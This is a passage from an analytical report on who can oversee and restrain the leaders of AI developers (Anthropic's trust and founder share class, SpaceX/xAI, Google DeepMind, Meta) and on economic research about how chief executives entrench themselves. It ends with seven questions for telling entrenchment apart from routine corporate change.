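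How good a defense they are depends on what percentage of them must agree. Mowshowitz's summary does not give the percentage, but OpenAI's 2023 crisis suggests that almost any threshold might be too low. About 97% of OpenAI's employees signed the letter demanding Altman's return, so they could have met even a 95% requirement in a vote of this kind.

The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's staff signed an open letter under pressure from colleagues, while a formal vote could give Anthropic's employees more time and privacy. Many of them joined because the company promised to be careful, so some might side with trustees who wanted to delay a dangerous model. But they also work for the founders and would have to live with the result. Rijo found that employees who leave for a competitor lose their Class E stock. This sensibly stops rivals from voting on Anthropic's affairs, but it also removes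 the votes of people who quit in protest and join another AI developer.

Overriding the trust has almost certainly become harder for investors. Under the old general route, they needed 85% of the voting power. If the new rule still counted general votes, all Class A shares combined would carry only 49.9%, so investors would need the founders' consent.

The founders' position has probably improved. Their earlier option required 75% of their own voting common stock, and perhaps the approval of other holders. They now have an option that depends on the consent of people they employ, who are certainly closer to them than outside investors were. It is impossible to say how much easier this is without the exact percentages.

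### If the trust wants a new chief executive

The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves. To have him dismissed, they would have to persuade the four directors they elect, and replace any who refused. Four votes out of seven are ordinarily enough. The founders' 50.1% would not help Amodei at this stage, because Class F has no vote on the trust's seats.

The plan would fail if the trust left one of its seats empty, as it did in 2026, or if someone used the approval requirement to keep the trust's candidate out. The trust would then need support from one of the three directors the founders elected, two of whom are the Amodeis.

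Amodei might keep his share of the founders' power even if he lost his job. The grounds Reuters lists for removing a founder from the company that holds the Class F share include quitting, dying, selling too many shares and removal for "cause," but not dismissal without cause. He might therefore still help choose three of the seven directors, and could join the other founders in asking employees to overrule the trust and bring him back.

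The trust would also face the practical problem that defeated OpenAI's board, which was its dependence on staff and business partners. Anthropic's co-founders run much of the technical work, with Tom Brown in charge of computing power and Chris Olah leading important research. A new chief executive would inherit about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due within a year and would need suppliers to keep delivering chips. Zinner points out that suppliers have contractual rights over financing and late rent, though nobody has shown that they have used these to pressure Anthropic. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023, but its offer to hire the staff did much to bring Altman back.

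### If the founders oppose the trust

If the four trust-elected directors wanted to hold back a model that the founders wanted to release, the four could outvote the other three directors 4–3, and the decision would not need a shareholder vote. The founders could replace the three directors they elect, but this would not change the result.

The founders cannot easily rewrite the charter, because the board ordinarily has to propose any amendment and the trust's directors could refuse. But the founders can vote down any proposal that needs a majority of the general vote, such as a merger, even if every director and public shareholder wants it.

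The founders would therefore turn to the employees. If enough employees agreed, the two groups could change the trust's powers and take control of the decision. The trust can rely on its board majority as long as employees stay neutral or side with it, but it could lose control quickly if they don't. Because the company uses stock to compete for AI researchers, a long delay might cost employees enough money to affect their votes.

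### If the founders disagree

If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, three founders might favor a merger while three oppose it and one abstains. If 60% of the Class A votes are in favor, the founders' 50.1% of the total vote divides into 30.06 points for the merger and 20.04 against. Adding the Class A shareholders' own votes brings the totals to 60% and 40%, so public shareholders decide the outcome as they would if the Class F share did not exist.

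The founders' Class A shares would still count in the vote after a deadlock. Dario Amodei would have some extra influence there, because Rijo found two irrevocable proxies that let him, as chief executive, vote shares belonging to charities. He might therefore have more influence in that vote than in the founders' own vote, which Reuters says is decided by simple majority.

A deadlock gives power to the investors whose influence Class F was supposed to limit, so the founders have good reason to settle their disputes in private. A founder with safety concerns might agree to something they dislike rather than let public shareholders decide. If four founders agree, the other three have no formal influence over the Class F vote.

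### If fewer than three founders remain

According to Lichtenberg, Class F lapses once the number of founders remaining in their jointly owned company, originally seven, has been below three for 90 days. Until then, the remaining founders keep the full 50.1% of the general vote, so if only three are left, two of them can control it.

Reuters describes the condition slightly differently, as two or fewer "co-founders or their successors." If successors count toward the minimum, the founders might be able to pass on their power and keep the share in effect long after they have left. That would greatly weaken Anthropic's argument for the share, which rests on the personal qualities of seven people.

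Once Class F is gone, public shareholders would fill the three seats that the founders now control. The board would then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, according to a Reuters report published by KSL. Replacing all three directors could take several annual meetings, which would slow a hostile buyer but also protect directors who were doing a bad job.

The trust would keep its four seats, because Class T has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The founders' half of the current override would also disappear, unless the trust agreement gives it to someone else. This design could eventually leave the trust stronger than it has ever been, but five of the seven founders would have to leave first, and none had left in the company's first five years.

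Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the trust. If someone with no commitment to the company's mission obtained the Class T share, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. This is a weak fallback because the law gives directors so much discretion in weighing public benefit against profit.

### Which powers changed hands

Most of the powers transferred in November 2026 went from investors to founders. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September that the company was asking shareholders to approve the change, so existing investors at least had a chance to refuse.

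| Power | Before the offering | After the offering |
|---|---|---|
| Electing four directors | The trust | The trust |
| Electing the two seats held by the Amodeis | Common shareholders | Founders, through Class F |
| Electing the investors' director | Voting preferred shareholders | Founders, through Class F |
| Deciding other general shareholder votes | Stockholders with votes | Founders, through Class F |
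| Overruling the trust | Supermajorities of stockholders | Founders and employees together |

The trust kept all its seats but lost a possible ally. Razavi owed her seat to investors, so in a close vote the trust's directors could hope to win her over against the Amodeis. The founders now choose who holds the third general seat. That director may be independent-minded, but the founders can vote to replace him or her.

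The change also helped the trust, because investors who want faster growth can no longer easily combine to remove it. Whether the trust is better off overall depends on whether its next serious opponents are shareholders or founders.

### Whom do the founders' votes protect?

Anthropic justifies Class F by saying that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." It points to commercial opportunities it has turned down. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill in cybersecurity, and chose to put its computing power into research and safety rather than build image and video generators. Shareholders who wanted quick returns might have objected to both decisions.

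The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the extra votes planned for Anthropic's founders were meant to insulate them from pressure by shareholders campaigning for changes. The founders had never had extra votes before. A public listing made such pressure more likely, since anyone with enough money can buy shares in a listed company.

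According to a Harvard paper that Fortune (2026) described in June, before the new share structure became public, Anthropic's governance was better than OpenAI's, but a supermajority of investors could end the trust. Class F probably prevents this. That is the best argument for the founders' votes, because it means they protect the trust as well as the people it oversees.

But Anthropic could have protected the trust without giving the votes to its founders. It could have required the trustees' consent to any change in their powers, or given the trust the deciding share of the general vote. Either would have stopped investors from overriding the trust just as well. The trust already elected a majority of directors, so the mission did not depend on the founders controlling the other three seats. Class F mostly adds protection for the founders against shareholders who might want to replace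 them, with or without good reason.

Anthropic might answer that the trust is still an experiment, and that somebody has to be able to correct its five part-time trustees if they appoint poor directors or misunderstand a technical risk. That is a fair argument for an override, but it does not explain why one should require the founders' participation, since they are the executives the trust is most likely to need to restrain.

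Seven founders are a better safeguard than one. Reuters contrasts Anthropic's plan with SpaceX, where the public offering concentrated power in Elon Musk. Dario Amodei needs three of the other founders to agree before he can direct the Class F vote, and the group was willing to leave OpenAI in 2020 over the company's direction. But they left together and have worked closely ever since, two of them are siblings, and all seven would lose influence if the trust prevailed.

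Class F therefore entrenches Anthropic's leaders somewhat against the trust as well as against shareholders, though how much depends on the employee vote. Anthropic could reduce Class F's effect on the trust, without giving investors more power, by requiring the trustees' consent to an override while the founders hold Class F.

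## What happens at developers without an independent oversight body?

At xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, no body independent of management can stop the release of a model or dismiss the person in charge. Elon Musk controls xAI through his voting shares in SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through his voting shares, and Google DeepMind's leaders answer to Google. These companies have made fewer visible changes to their governance in recent years than OpenAI or Anthropic, largely because they had less independent oversight to change.

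### xAI's short time as a benefit corporation

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, started in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, a legal form similar to Delaware's PBC. Its stated aim was a "material positive impact on society and the environment," according to The Decoder. Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess its progress every year and to publish a report. By May 9, 2024, xAI had given up the status, as TipRanks relays from CNBC's reporting on the state's records. Earlier that year, Musk had sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

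xAI made the change quietly, and the public learned of it only in 2025, after a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology found the filings. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) was still listing xAI among the AI companies that had chosen the PBC form. So was Musk's own lawyer, in court papers against OpenAI, according to a summary of CNBC's story on Dailymotion.

xAI's loss of benefit corporation status barely affected who could restrain Musk, because he already controlled the company, but it ended xAI's duty to report to the public. xAI never published an impact report, though it held the status for less than a year and a half, so perhaps only one was due.

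### From xAI to SpaceX

In March 2025 xAI acquired X, formerly Twitter, and the merged company did not restore the benefit status. Musk's SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) treats both deals as transactions between companies "under common control," because Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time, so neither merger changed who ran xAI.

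They did avoid some checks that apply when one person controls both sides of a deal. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on directors' legal liability, relays a list of what two public companies under Musk would ordinarily have needed: a committee of independent directors, outside advisers, opinions on the fairness of the price, a shareholder vote and detailed disclosure. An unhappy shareholder would probably have sued as well. SpaceX was still private in February. In *Letter to SpaceX re* (2026), Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, who run or oversee public pension funds in New York and California with more than $1 trillion, complained that the deal had gone ahead without the usual independent committee.

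SpaceX went public in June 2026 with two classes of shares. Class A shares have one vote each and Class B shares have ten. After the underwriters bought all the extra shares available to them (SpaceX, 2026), there were about 7.46 billion Class A shares and 5.70 billion Class B shares. Musk holds 849 million Class A shares and 5.22 billion Class B shares. This gives him about 53.0 billion of the 64.4 billion votes, or 82.3%, with about 46% of the shares.

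SpaceX's Class B shareholders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five on a board of nine. Musk can elect the other four too, because he has most of the combined vote. Under the charter, only Class B shareholders can remove him as director, chairman or chief executive, and he owns 91.6% of Class B. Molla points out in *SpaceX filings reportedly show no one can fire Elon Musk except Elon Musk* that boards can ordinarily fire a chief executive even at companies whose founders hold extra votes. SpaceX's directors lack the power that OpenAI's directors used to dismiss Altman in 2023, although OpenAI's directors could not make that decision last.

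Musk could keep this power with a very small stake. Class B shares generally turn into Class A when their owner sells them, so each sale shrinks the class. Other people hold about 477 million Class B shares. If they kept them all, Musk could sell everything except slightly more than 477 million of his own Class B shares, about 3.6% of the company, and still choose most of the directors and decide whether to remove himself. (He can already vote 1.3 billion Class B shares that he has yet to earn, and might not be free to sell those.)

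The listing improved oversight in a few respects. SpaceX now has to publish audited accounts and keep an audit committee of only independent directors. Musk's share of the votes also fell slightly, from the 85.1% that Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported before the offering. But SpaceX uses the exemptions for controlled companies, so it does not need a majority of independent directors on its board. Its bylaws also require shareholders to hold 3% of the stock, worth about $53 billion at the offering price, to sue directors on the company's behalf or put most kinds of proposal to a vote.

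In a letter on May 13, the pension officials had asked SpaceX to drop that threshold, limit the extra votes to seven years and let someone other than Musk decide on his removal. SpaceX published its registration statement a week later, and Fortune (2026) found that it contained every provision they had criticized. Investors of that size can usually at least get a company to negotiate, but these funds expected to end up owning the shares anyway because they track stock indexes that SpaceX was likely to join.

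### DeepMind's attempts to keep some independence from Google

Before OpenAI existed, DeepMind's founders tried to put their most powerful technology under outside control. In the year before Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) DeepMind might build, according to 9to5Google, which drew on reporting by the magazine *1843*. Google could not take over DeepMind's intellectual property on its own. On paper, this gave the board a stronger power than any that OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust holds now, since neither would have the final decision on what to do with AGI.

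The board was much less impressive in practice. Its membership was secret, but all three of DeepMind's founders were rumored to be on it. If they were, the board was at least partly a way for them to keep control, and independence from Google would not have made it independent of them.

A DeepMind safety board, possibly the same body, held a meeting at SpaceX. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, quotes the book's account, in which Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended, heard DeepMind's plans and then backed OpenAI as a competitor. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, felt betrayed. The episode illustrates a problem with choosing overseers from the few people who understand a new technology, since they may also want to build it.

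DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more autonomous legal structure inside Google. Fudzilla reported that Hassabis told staff in 2021 that the effort was over and that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Google said the board included Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who had moved to Google. A board of a company's own executives cannot restrain that company, though it can catch mistakes. It is unclear whether the 2014 clause on AGI still applies.

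The founders had the most bargaining power just before they sold the company, when Google wanted something from them. Afterwards, they needed Google's money and computers and had much less to offer in return.

### Google's outside panels and internal councils

In 2019 Google also set up an outside panel, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, to advise on AI, then canceled it after critics objected to some of the members. The same month, it was reportedly disbanding a British panel that had reviewed DeepMind's health care work since 2016, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*. Canceling the council is poor evidence that Google's leaders wanted to escape oversight, because outsiders had demanded changes to it and its role was only advisory. Still, both closures show how easily a company can end a panel that has no right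 to block changes to the panel's powers.

Two internal councils now review Google DeepMind's work. The Responsibility and Safety Council checks projects against Google's AI principles. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice president, co-chair it, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council, which studies extreme risks and makes recommendations (Google DeepMind, 2025).

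In describing the councils, Google DeepMind does not say who appoints their members. All three leaders are company executives, so Hassabis and his superiors at Google can presumably replace or overrule them. The councils may still be useful, because Legg has far more technical knowledge than most corporate directors and people inside the company can raise a concern months before an outside committee would hear of it. The councils resemble OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, except that no independent committee can block a release they support.

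The rules the councils work with are similar. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability levels at which a model could do severe harm. If a model reaches one, staff add protections, assess the remaining risk and decide whether it is acceptable. They may consider whether competitors already offer equally capable models with few safeguards, since Google's release would then add little risk. Outside experts take part "as needed," so Google decides when to involve them.

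The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework tightened security, added earlier thresholds that require some action before a model could do severe harm, and introduced a section on governance. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI welcomes the new thresholds but calls the governance section thin because it does not specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

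### Meta's founder and its content board

Founder Mark Zuckerberg has controlled Meta since it went public. He holds most of its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, giving him a majority of all votes. Fortune (2026) notes that Google's parent, Alphabet, also has two classes of voting shares.

Meta's directors have more formal power than SpaceX's because they can dismiss their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. But Zuckerberg can also replace them. If they voted to hold back a model he wanted to release, he could elect a new board and release it later. The directors can still argue with him and delay a release, and they might stop it if he would rather avoid a public fight.

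Meta has an independent Oversight Board for content moderation. Since 2020, its outside experts have reviewed Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Meta has agreed to follow the board's rulings on individual posts, but the board's broader policy recommendations are not binding. The board can consider an AI-generated image once someone posts it on Facebook, but it has no say over how Meta trains its AI models, which tests they must pass, or whether Meta should release them.

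Meta's Oversight Board has only the authority Meta gave it, which includes none of the six powers that matter for overseeing an AI developer. Meta created the board to settle disputes about speech. Accepting a ruling on one post costs the company little, but a ruling against a new model could cost it billions of dollars, and Zuckerberg has no legal obligation to let outsiders make one.

Meta and xAI have published safety frameworks, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A framework gives outsiders a standard to hold a company to, but it restrains the company's leader only if someone else can enforce it.

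### The level of oversight and its direction

If AI developers were ranked by how rarely they had weakened oversight since late 2023, Meta would be near the top with a clean record, even though Zuckerberg can replace its entire board. OpenAI would rank low because of its recapitalization, and Anthropic would lose points for its founders' Class F share.

A measure of changes in oversight cannot show a decline where oversight is already as low as it can go, which statisticians call a floor effect. Meta had no independent body to weaken, and Musk could hardly gain more control of xAI than he started with. OpenAI's structure before the recapitalization, by contrast, was so demanding that almost any change would weaken it. A comparison of developers therefore has to include how much oversight each one has, as well as whether it has increased or decreased.

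| Developer | Who ultimately chooses its leaders | Independent body with explicit power to stop a release | Direction since late 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation, through directors who mostly sit on both boards | Safety and Security Committee | Weaker overall, but with a stronger safety committee |
| Anthropic | The trust, through four of seven board seats | None | Mixed: the trust gained seats, the founders gained votes |
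| xAI | Musk | None | Slightly weaker |
| Google DeepMind | Google | None | Little visible change |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | None | Little visible change |

Google DeepMind looks stable in the table because its oversight weakened before the table's starting date. A comparison that began in 2014 would show it going from a contract that gave an ethics board control of AGI to a set of internal councils, which is arguably a greater loss of oversight than OpenAI's.

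A leader who removes a check reveals something about how he regards it, and people may have joined or funded the company because the check existed. Those are fair reasons to judge OpenAI more harshly than its present structure alone would justify. Zuckerberg never promised that an independent body could stop Meta's models, so he has broken no such promise. But the public's risk from a bad decision depends on who can stop it today.

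Governance changes are also easier to find at some companies than at others. OpenAI has to notify two attorneys general of important changes, and Anthropic has published its trust agreement. Google can reorganize an internal council without disclosing it, and xAI's change of legal status went unnoticed for at least a year. A company may have few known changes partly because it discloses little.

Judging companies only by whether their oversight has become stronger or weaker would also discourage new developers from setting up oversight bodies. A founder who set up a strong trust and later weakened it slightly would attract more criticism than one who never set up anything. At companies that already lack an independent oversight body, the changes to look for are new safeguards. SpaceX could adopt the seven-year limit on extra votes that the pension officials requested, and Google could appoint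 someone outside DeepMind's management with the power to block a release.

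## What does research on other companies say about how leaders entrench themselves?

AI developers are too few and too young for statistics about them to mean much. There are thousands of listed companies, however, and economists have spent decades studying how their chief executives gain influence over the boards that supervise them. Most of this research concerns shareholders' money rather than public safety, but some of the mechanisms would work just as well at a company without ordinary shareholders.

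### How success weakens a board

Chief executives usually help to choose their own directors, yet some boards still dismiss them. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, explained this with a model of bargaining. The players are the chief executive and the existing directors, and there is also a pool of possible successors. Nobody knows exactly how able the chief executive is. The model runs as follows:

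1. The company does well or badly, and the directors revise their opinion of the chief executive's ability.
2. They either hire a successor or keep the chief executive and bargain over pay and over who fills vacant board seats.
3. The directors decide whether to investigate the chief executive's ability further. This takes effort, and independent directors are more willing to make it.
4. If they investigate and dislike what they learn, they can still hire a successor.
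5. The company earns its final profit, which tends to be higher under an abler leader.

A chief executive who has survived the second step already has the job, so an investigation cannot help them but could get them fired if it turns up bad news. They therefore want directors who are less likely to investigate.

The directors would rather stay as independent as they are, but giving up a little independence hurts them less than raising the chief executive's pay. Suppose they prefer a level of independence *i*\* and agree to a lower level *i*. Near the preferred level, their loss is roughly proportional to (*i*\* − *i*)², so a small concession does them very little harm, and one twice as large does four times as much. An extra dollar of pay always costs a full dollar. A chief executive with bargaining power therefore gets some of the reward as a less independent board.

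The model predicts that successful chief executives will face less independent boards and that unsuccessful ones will lose their jobs. Successful chief executives have bargaining power because they seem better than any available successor. Nobody in the model behaves improperly, and shareholders may benefit from the bargain, so a decline in a board's independence does not by itself prove abuse.

Graham, Kim and Leary (2019), in *CEO-Board Dynamics*, compared such predictions with records of American companies from 1918 to 2011, covering more than 16,000 chief executives. Boards did become less independent the longer a chief executive stayed, especially after good results, but the effect was tiny. The independent share fell by about 0.14 percentage points a year, so a board of ten would take some 70 years to replace one independent director with a dependent one. A board's initial independence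 predicted its independence 30 years later far better than any other factor did.

The researchers also looked at chief executives who died in office, because a death, unlike a resignation, is rarely a response to the company's prospects. The share price did about 3% better on news of the death when the chief executive had been powerful (a founder, a long-serving leader or also the board's chair) than when the chief executive had been less powerful. If powerful leaders had held their positions only because of rare ability, their deaths should have hurt the share price more. The result suggests that some had stayed on after they stopped being the best person for the job.

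### Directors appointed under the chief executive

A director can be formally independent, with no job at the company and no relatives there, and still feel loyal to the person who was in charge when he or she joined. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, measured this with a simple ratio:

co-option = directors appointed after the chief executive took office ÷ all directors

Co-option is the share of directors who joined the board after the chief executive took over, so it is 0.6 if six of ten did. In one study's sample, drawn from the 1,500 companies in Standard & Poor's main American indices between 1996 and 2010, the average was 0.47. About 69% of directors were formally independent, so many of them were co-opted too.

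Boards are more likely to force out a chief executive after the company's shares do badly. When co-option rose by one standard deviation, equal to about three seats on a board of ten, that link weakened by almost two-thirds. On a fully co-opted board, it nearly disappeared. For the same increase in co-option, the chief executive's pay rose by about 7%, or $345,000 a year, but did not become more dependent on results.

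The share of formally independent directors on a board explained little about how well it supervised the chief executive. Supervision tended to be stronger when the independent directors had joined before the chief executive than when they had joined after. The earlier directors had often hired the chief executive and had no reason to be grateful for their seats.

Co-opted boards did not force out fewer chief executives overall. In the main regressions, which cover only companies that had forced out at least one, these boards forced out more at any plausible level of share returns, but their decisions were less closely tied to those returns. The data on dismissals are rough because companies often describe them as resignations, and Coles and colleagues counted any departure before the age of 60 as forced.

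Co-option and high pay might also occur together for another reason, such as a company's unusually good prospects. To address this, the researchers used a rule change from 2002, when the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began requiring most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short generally added new directors, who by definition joined after the chief executive. The reform was meant to make boards stricter, but it therefore raised co-option. The results in this test were broadly the same as before.

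Graham and colleagues noticed another side effect of the 2002 rules. Boards no longer became less independent the longer a chief executive stayed, but chief executives became more likely to chair the board as well. A successful leader could therefore still get a friendlier board by becoming its chair.

Co-option may have benefits. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links it to more innovation, mainly through co-opted independent directors, and suggests that managers take more risks when they are less likely to lose their jobs over a failed project. This is an advantage for an ordinary company's shareholders, but at an AI developer, an oversight body may have to restrain a leader's willingness to take risks.

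### Rules that protect managers from removal

Leaders can also protect themselves through a company's charter and bylaws. *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices*, a 2003 paper by Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, listed 24 rules that limit shareholders' power and scored about 1,500 large American companies by how many of the rules applied to each. It called companies that scored five or lower "democracies" and those that scored 14 or higher "dictatorships."

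From September 1990 to the end of 1999, the democracies' shares outperformed the dictatorships' by 8.5% a year. By 1999, each additional point on the index was associated with a Tobin's Q 11.4 percentage points lower. Tobin's Q is the market value of a company's assets divided by their value in its accounts, and researchers use it as a rough measure of how well a company uses what it owns.

Gompers and colleagues considered three explanations for the gap and did not claim that the rules caused it. Protected managers might have wasted more money than investors expected. Managers who foresaw trouble might have protected themselves in advance. Or the protected companies might have had other features that were linked to poor performance in the 1990s. They found some support for the first explanation and none for the second. Other features of the companies could account for up to a third of the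 gap.

In *What Matters in Corporate Governance?* (2009), Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell suspected that most of the 24 rules did not matter. They picked out the six that shareholders regularly voted to abolish, checked the choice with six leading takeover lawyers, and called the result the entrenchment index.

| Provision | How it protects managers | Share of companies in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered board | Only about a third of the seats come up for election each year | About 60% |
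| Limits on bylaw amendments | A simple majority of shareholders cannot rewrite the bylaws | About 23% |
| Supermajority for mergers | A minority can block a sale of the company | About 32% |
| Supermajority for charter amendments | A minority can block changes to the charter | About 3% |
| Poison pill | Makes a hostile purchase of shares ruinously expensive | 55–60% |
| Golden parachute | Pays executives who lose their jobs in a takeover | About 70% |

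"What Matters in Corporate Governance?" examined 24 governance rules, using data on 1,400 to 1,800 companies at a time, and identified six that help entrench managers. Each additional rule of the six was associated with a Tobin's Q (a company's market value relative to the replacement cost of its assets) about 4% lower, after adjusting for industry. Between 1990 and 2003, shares in companies with none of the six outperformed shares in companies with five or six by about 7% a year. The other 18 rules were not linked to lower company value or returns.

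Bebchuk and colleagues acknowledged that low value might lead to entrenchment instead of the reverse, since managers of struggling companies have more reason to adopt these protections. They found that companies that were heavily protected in 1990 had lower values years later, even after accounting for their 1990 value, and that companies lost value as they added provisions. Both results make it less likely that reverse causation explains the whole link, but neither rules it out.

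More than 300 studies had used the entrenchment index by May 2015, according to Harvard Law School's *More than 300 research papers have applied the entrenchment index* (2015). *What Matters in Governance?* (2017) challenges the earlier results with new data and rejects the idea that good governance is the same as stronger shareholder rights.

Researchers disagree most about staggered boards. Cremers, Litov and Sepe (2013), in *Staggered Boards and Firm Value, Revisited*, studied companies from 1978 to 2011. Like earlier researchers, they found that companies with staggered boards were worth less than others at any given time. But when they tracked individual companies over time, they found that a company's value rose after it adopted a staggered board and fell after it dropped one.

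A staggered board can raise a company's value even if companies with staggered boards tend to have lower values than those without them. Suppose a company with a Tobin's Q of 1.0 adopts a staggered board and rises to 1.1, while its competitor without one stays at 1.5. Comparing the two makes the staggered board look harmful, but the company already had the lower value before adopting it.

*Staggered boards and long-term firm value, revisited*, published in 2017, found no evidence that staggered boards reduce a company's value, and found a positive effect at innovative companies and those that depend heavily on employees, suppliers or customers. The paper suggests that a staggered board reassures these groups that the company will not abandon long projects. Later studies by other researchers, with more controls, found no significant effect in either direction. The effect on value is therefore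 unsettled, but entrenchment depends on how easily directors can be removed, and a staggered board slows their removal.

### Founders with extra votes

Neither index covers companies with dual-class shares, where one class carries more votes than another. Bebchuk and colleagues left them out because a founder with enough extra votes hardly needs the six provisions.

Companies with more than one class of shares used to be unusual. They made up 10.3% of companies going public in the United States between 1980 and 2025, according to Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, but 41.1% (37 of 90) in 2025 alone. Among technology companies, the figure jumped from 5.7% in 2014 to 36.8% in 2015.

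Ritter also compared their returns over the first three years with those of the market and of similar companies.

| Companies that went public, 1980–2024 | Number | Compared with the market | Compared with similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, several classes | 309 | +13.8 points | +18.6 points |
| Technology, one class | 3,025 | −15.4 points | −2.4 points |
| Other, several classes | 615 | −17.1 points | −12.1 points |
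| Other, one class | 5,304 | −25.8 points | −13.8 points |

Extra votes clearly did not ruin these companies, but their advantage over similar companies is almost entirely in technology. In the bargaining model, investors are more likely to accept a founder's demand for extra votes if the company looks exceptional. The votes may therefore be a sign of a promising company and have little to do with its later success.

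Three years is also too short to test the main objection to founder control. Bebchuk and Kastiel accepted in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that extra votes might make sense when a company goes public, but argued that the benefits can disappear over time. A founder who was the right leader at first may not be after 20 years, when the technology and the company have changed.

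The founder may also have little reason to give up control once it harms the company. If giving up the extra votes would make a company worth $10 billion more, a founder with 10% of the shares would gain $1 billion and might agree. A founder with 2% would gain $200 million, and keeping control could easily seem worth more. A founder who sells or gives away shares but keeps the votes, as Anthropic's founders can, therefore has less and less financial reason to give up control.

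Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed that extra votes expire after a fixed period, such as 10 or 15 years, unless shareholders unconnected to the founder vote to extend them. Sharfman (2019), in *The Undesirability of Mandatory Time-Based Sunsets in Dual Class Share Structures*, opposed making this compulsory. Some companies that adopted an expiry date have later sought to extend it, as Berger, Fisch and Solomon (2024) describe in *Extending dual-class stock*. Delaware's courts have reviewed some extensions under a strict fairness standard, but accepted one at the advertising technology company Trade Desk.

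### When the overseer is a trust or a nonprofit

These studies measure returns, pay and dismissals. *The Social Costs (and Benefits) of Dual-Class Stock* (Shill, 2023) is unusual in covering effects on society. A board that held back a dangerous AI model would probably lower its company's returns, so it would look like a bad board in most of this research.

The indices apply least well to AI developers. Gompers and colleagues could assume that whatever weakened shareholders strengthened managers, because an ordinary company has hardly anyone else who could gain the power. An index based on that assumption would count the powers of Anthropic's trust as a gain for management, even though the trustees could use them against the managers.

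Takeover defenses also matter less when a trust or nonprofit controls the board, because a hostile buyer could not take control by buying ordinary shares. Very large companies also rarely needed these defenses. In 2002, only one of the 15 companies worth more than $100 billion had more than three of the six provisions. A giant AI developer without a poison pill may therefore be no easier to take over than one with a poison pill.

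Supermajority rules remain important, but they can protect either a chief executive, by requiring two-thirds of directors to agree to a dismissal, or a trust, by requiring 85% of shareholders to agree to override it. Counting supermajority rules, as both indices do, would treat these two rules as equivalent.

The bargaining model applies best to AI developers, because trustees and nonprofit directors can worry about who would run the company if they dismissed its leader, even if they own no shares. They are likely to concede most when the company is doing well and its leader seems irreplaceable, so oversight may weaken during a boom without any scandal to draw attention to it. The model leaves out employees' threats to follow a dismissed leader, which gave OpenAI's leader much of his bargaining power in 2023. An oversight body could strengthen its position by preparing a successor whom staff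 would accept, long before it expects to need one.

Co-option also matters, but the ratio has to be interpreted carefully. Nine of the eleven directors on the OpenAI Foundation's board joined when Altman returned in 2023 or later. Counting from his return, that gives a ratio of 0.82, well above the average of 0.47, but it counts Christiano, a critic of the industry's safeguards, the same as a friend of the chief executive. At a company whose founder has always been in charge, the ratio is almost uninformative because every director who joined later counts as co-opted.

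A director's appointment date is only a proxy for the chief executive's influence over the choice. At Anthropic, trustees elect most of the directors, so it is more useful to ask who chose the trustees and whether executives had a say. If members of an oversight body choose their own successors, as nonprofit boards and Anthropic's trustees commonly do, a majority friendly to executives can keep itself in power indefinitely. Shareholders at an ordinary company can try to vote such a board out.

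## Which changes point to entrenchment rather than routine corporate change?

Under the same written rules, a board that chooses its own successors may hold a company to its mission for decades or keep a failing leader in the job for just as long. To tell entrenchment from routine corporate change, an observer has to look at who gained from a change, what the overseers lost and how hard the change would be to reverse.

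There is no agreed test for telling entrenchment from routine corporate change. The seven questions below were written for this report and draw on the powers that oversight bodies hold, research on other companies, and the record of the AI developers. Nobody has tried them on a large set of cases with known outcomes.

### Seven questions about a change

1. Who gains the power? Trustees or regulators who gain it can still restrain the company's leaders. If the leaders themselves gain it, they have fewer people to answer to.
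2. Which power do the overseers lose? The right to choose directors, dismiss the chief executive, halt a release or block changes to their own powers matters far more than the right to receive an annual report.
3. Can others undo the change without the consent of whoever gained from it? A bad rule that next year's directors can repeal does less damage than one that lasts until the chief executive agrees to give it up.
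4. Did the change follow a dispute with the overseers? Leaders have the most reason to weaken a body that has just opposed them. But a dispute can also expose a real defect in the rules.
5. Did the company disclose the change, and did the losing body or a regulator agree? Agreement counts for more if the body could safely have refused.
6. Does an equal safeguard replace the lost one? A company that closes a committee and gives its powers to a better one has lost nothing.
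7. Do successive changes run the same way? A company can explain almost any single change, but a long run of changes that all protect the same person is harder to explain.

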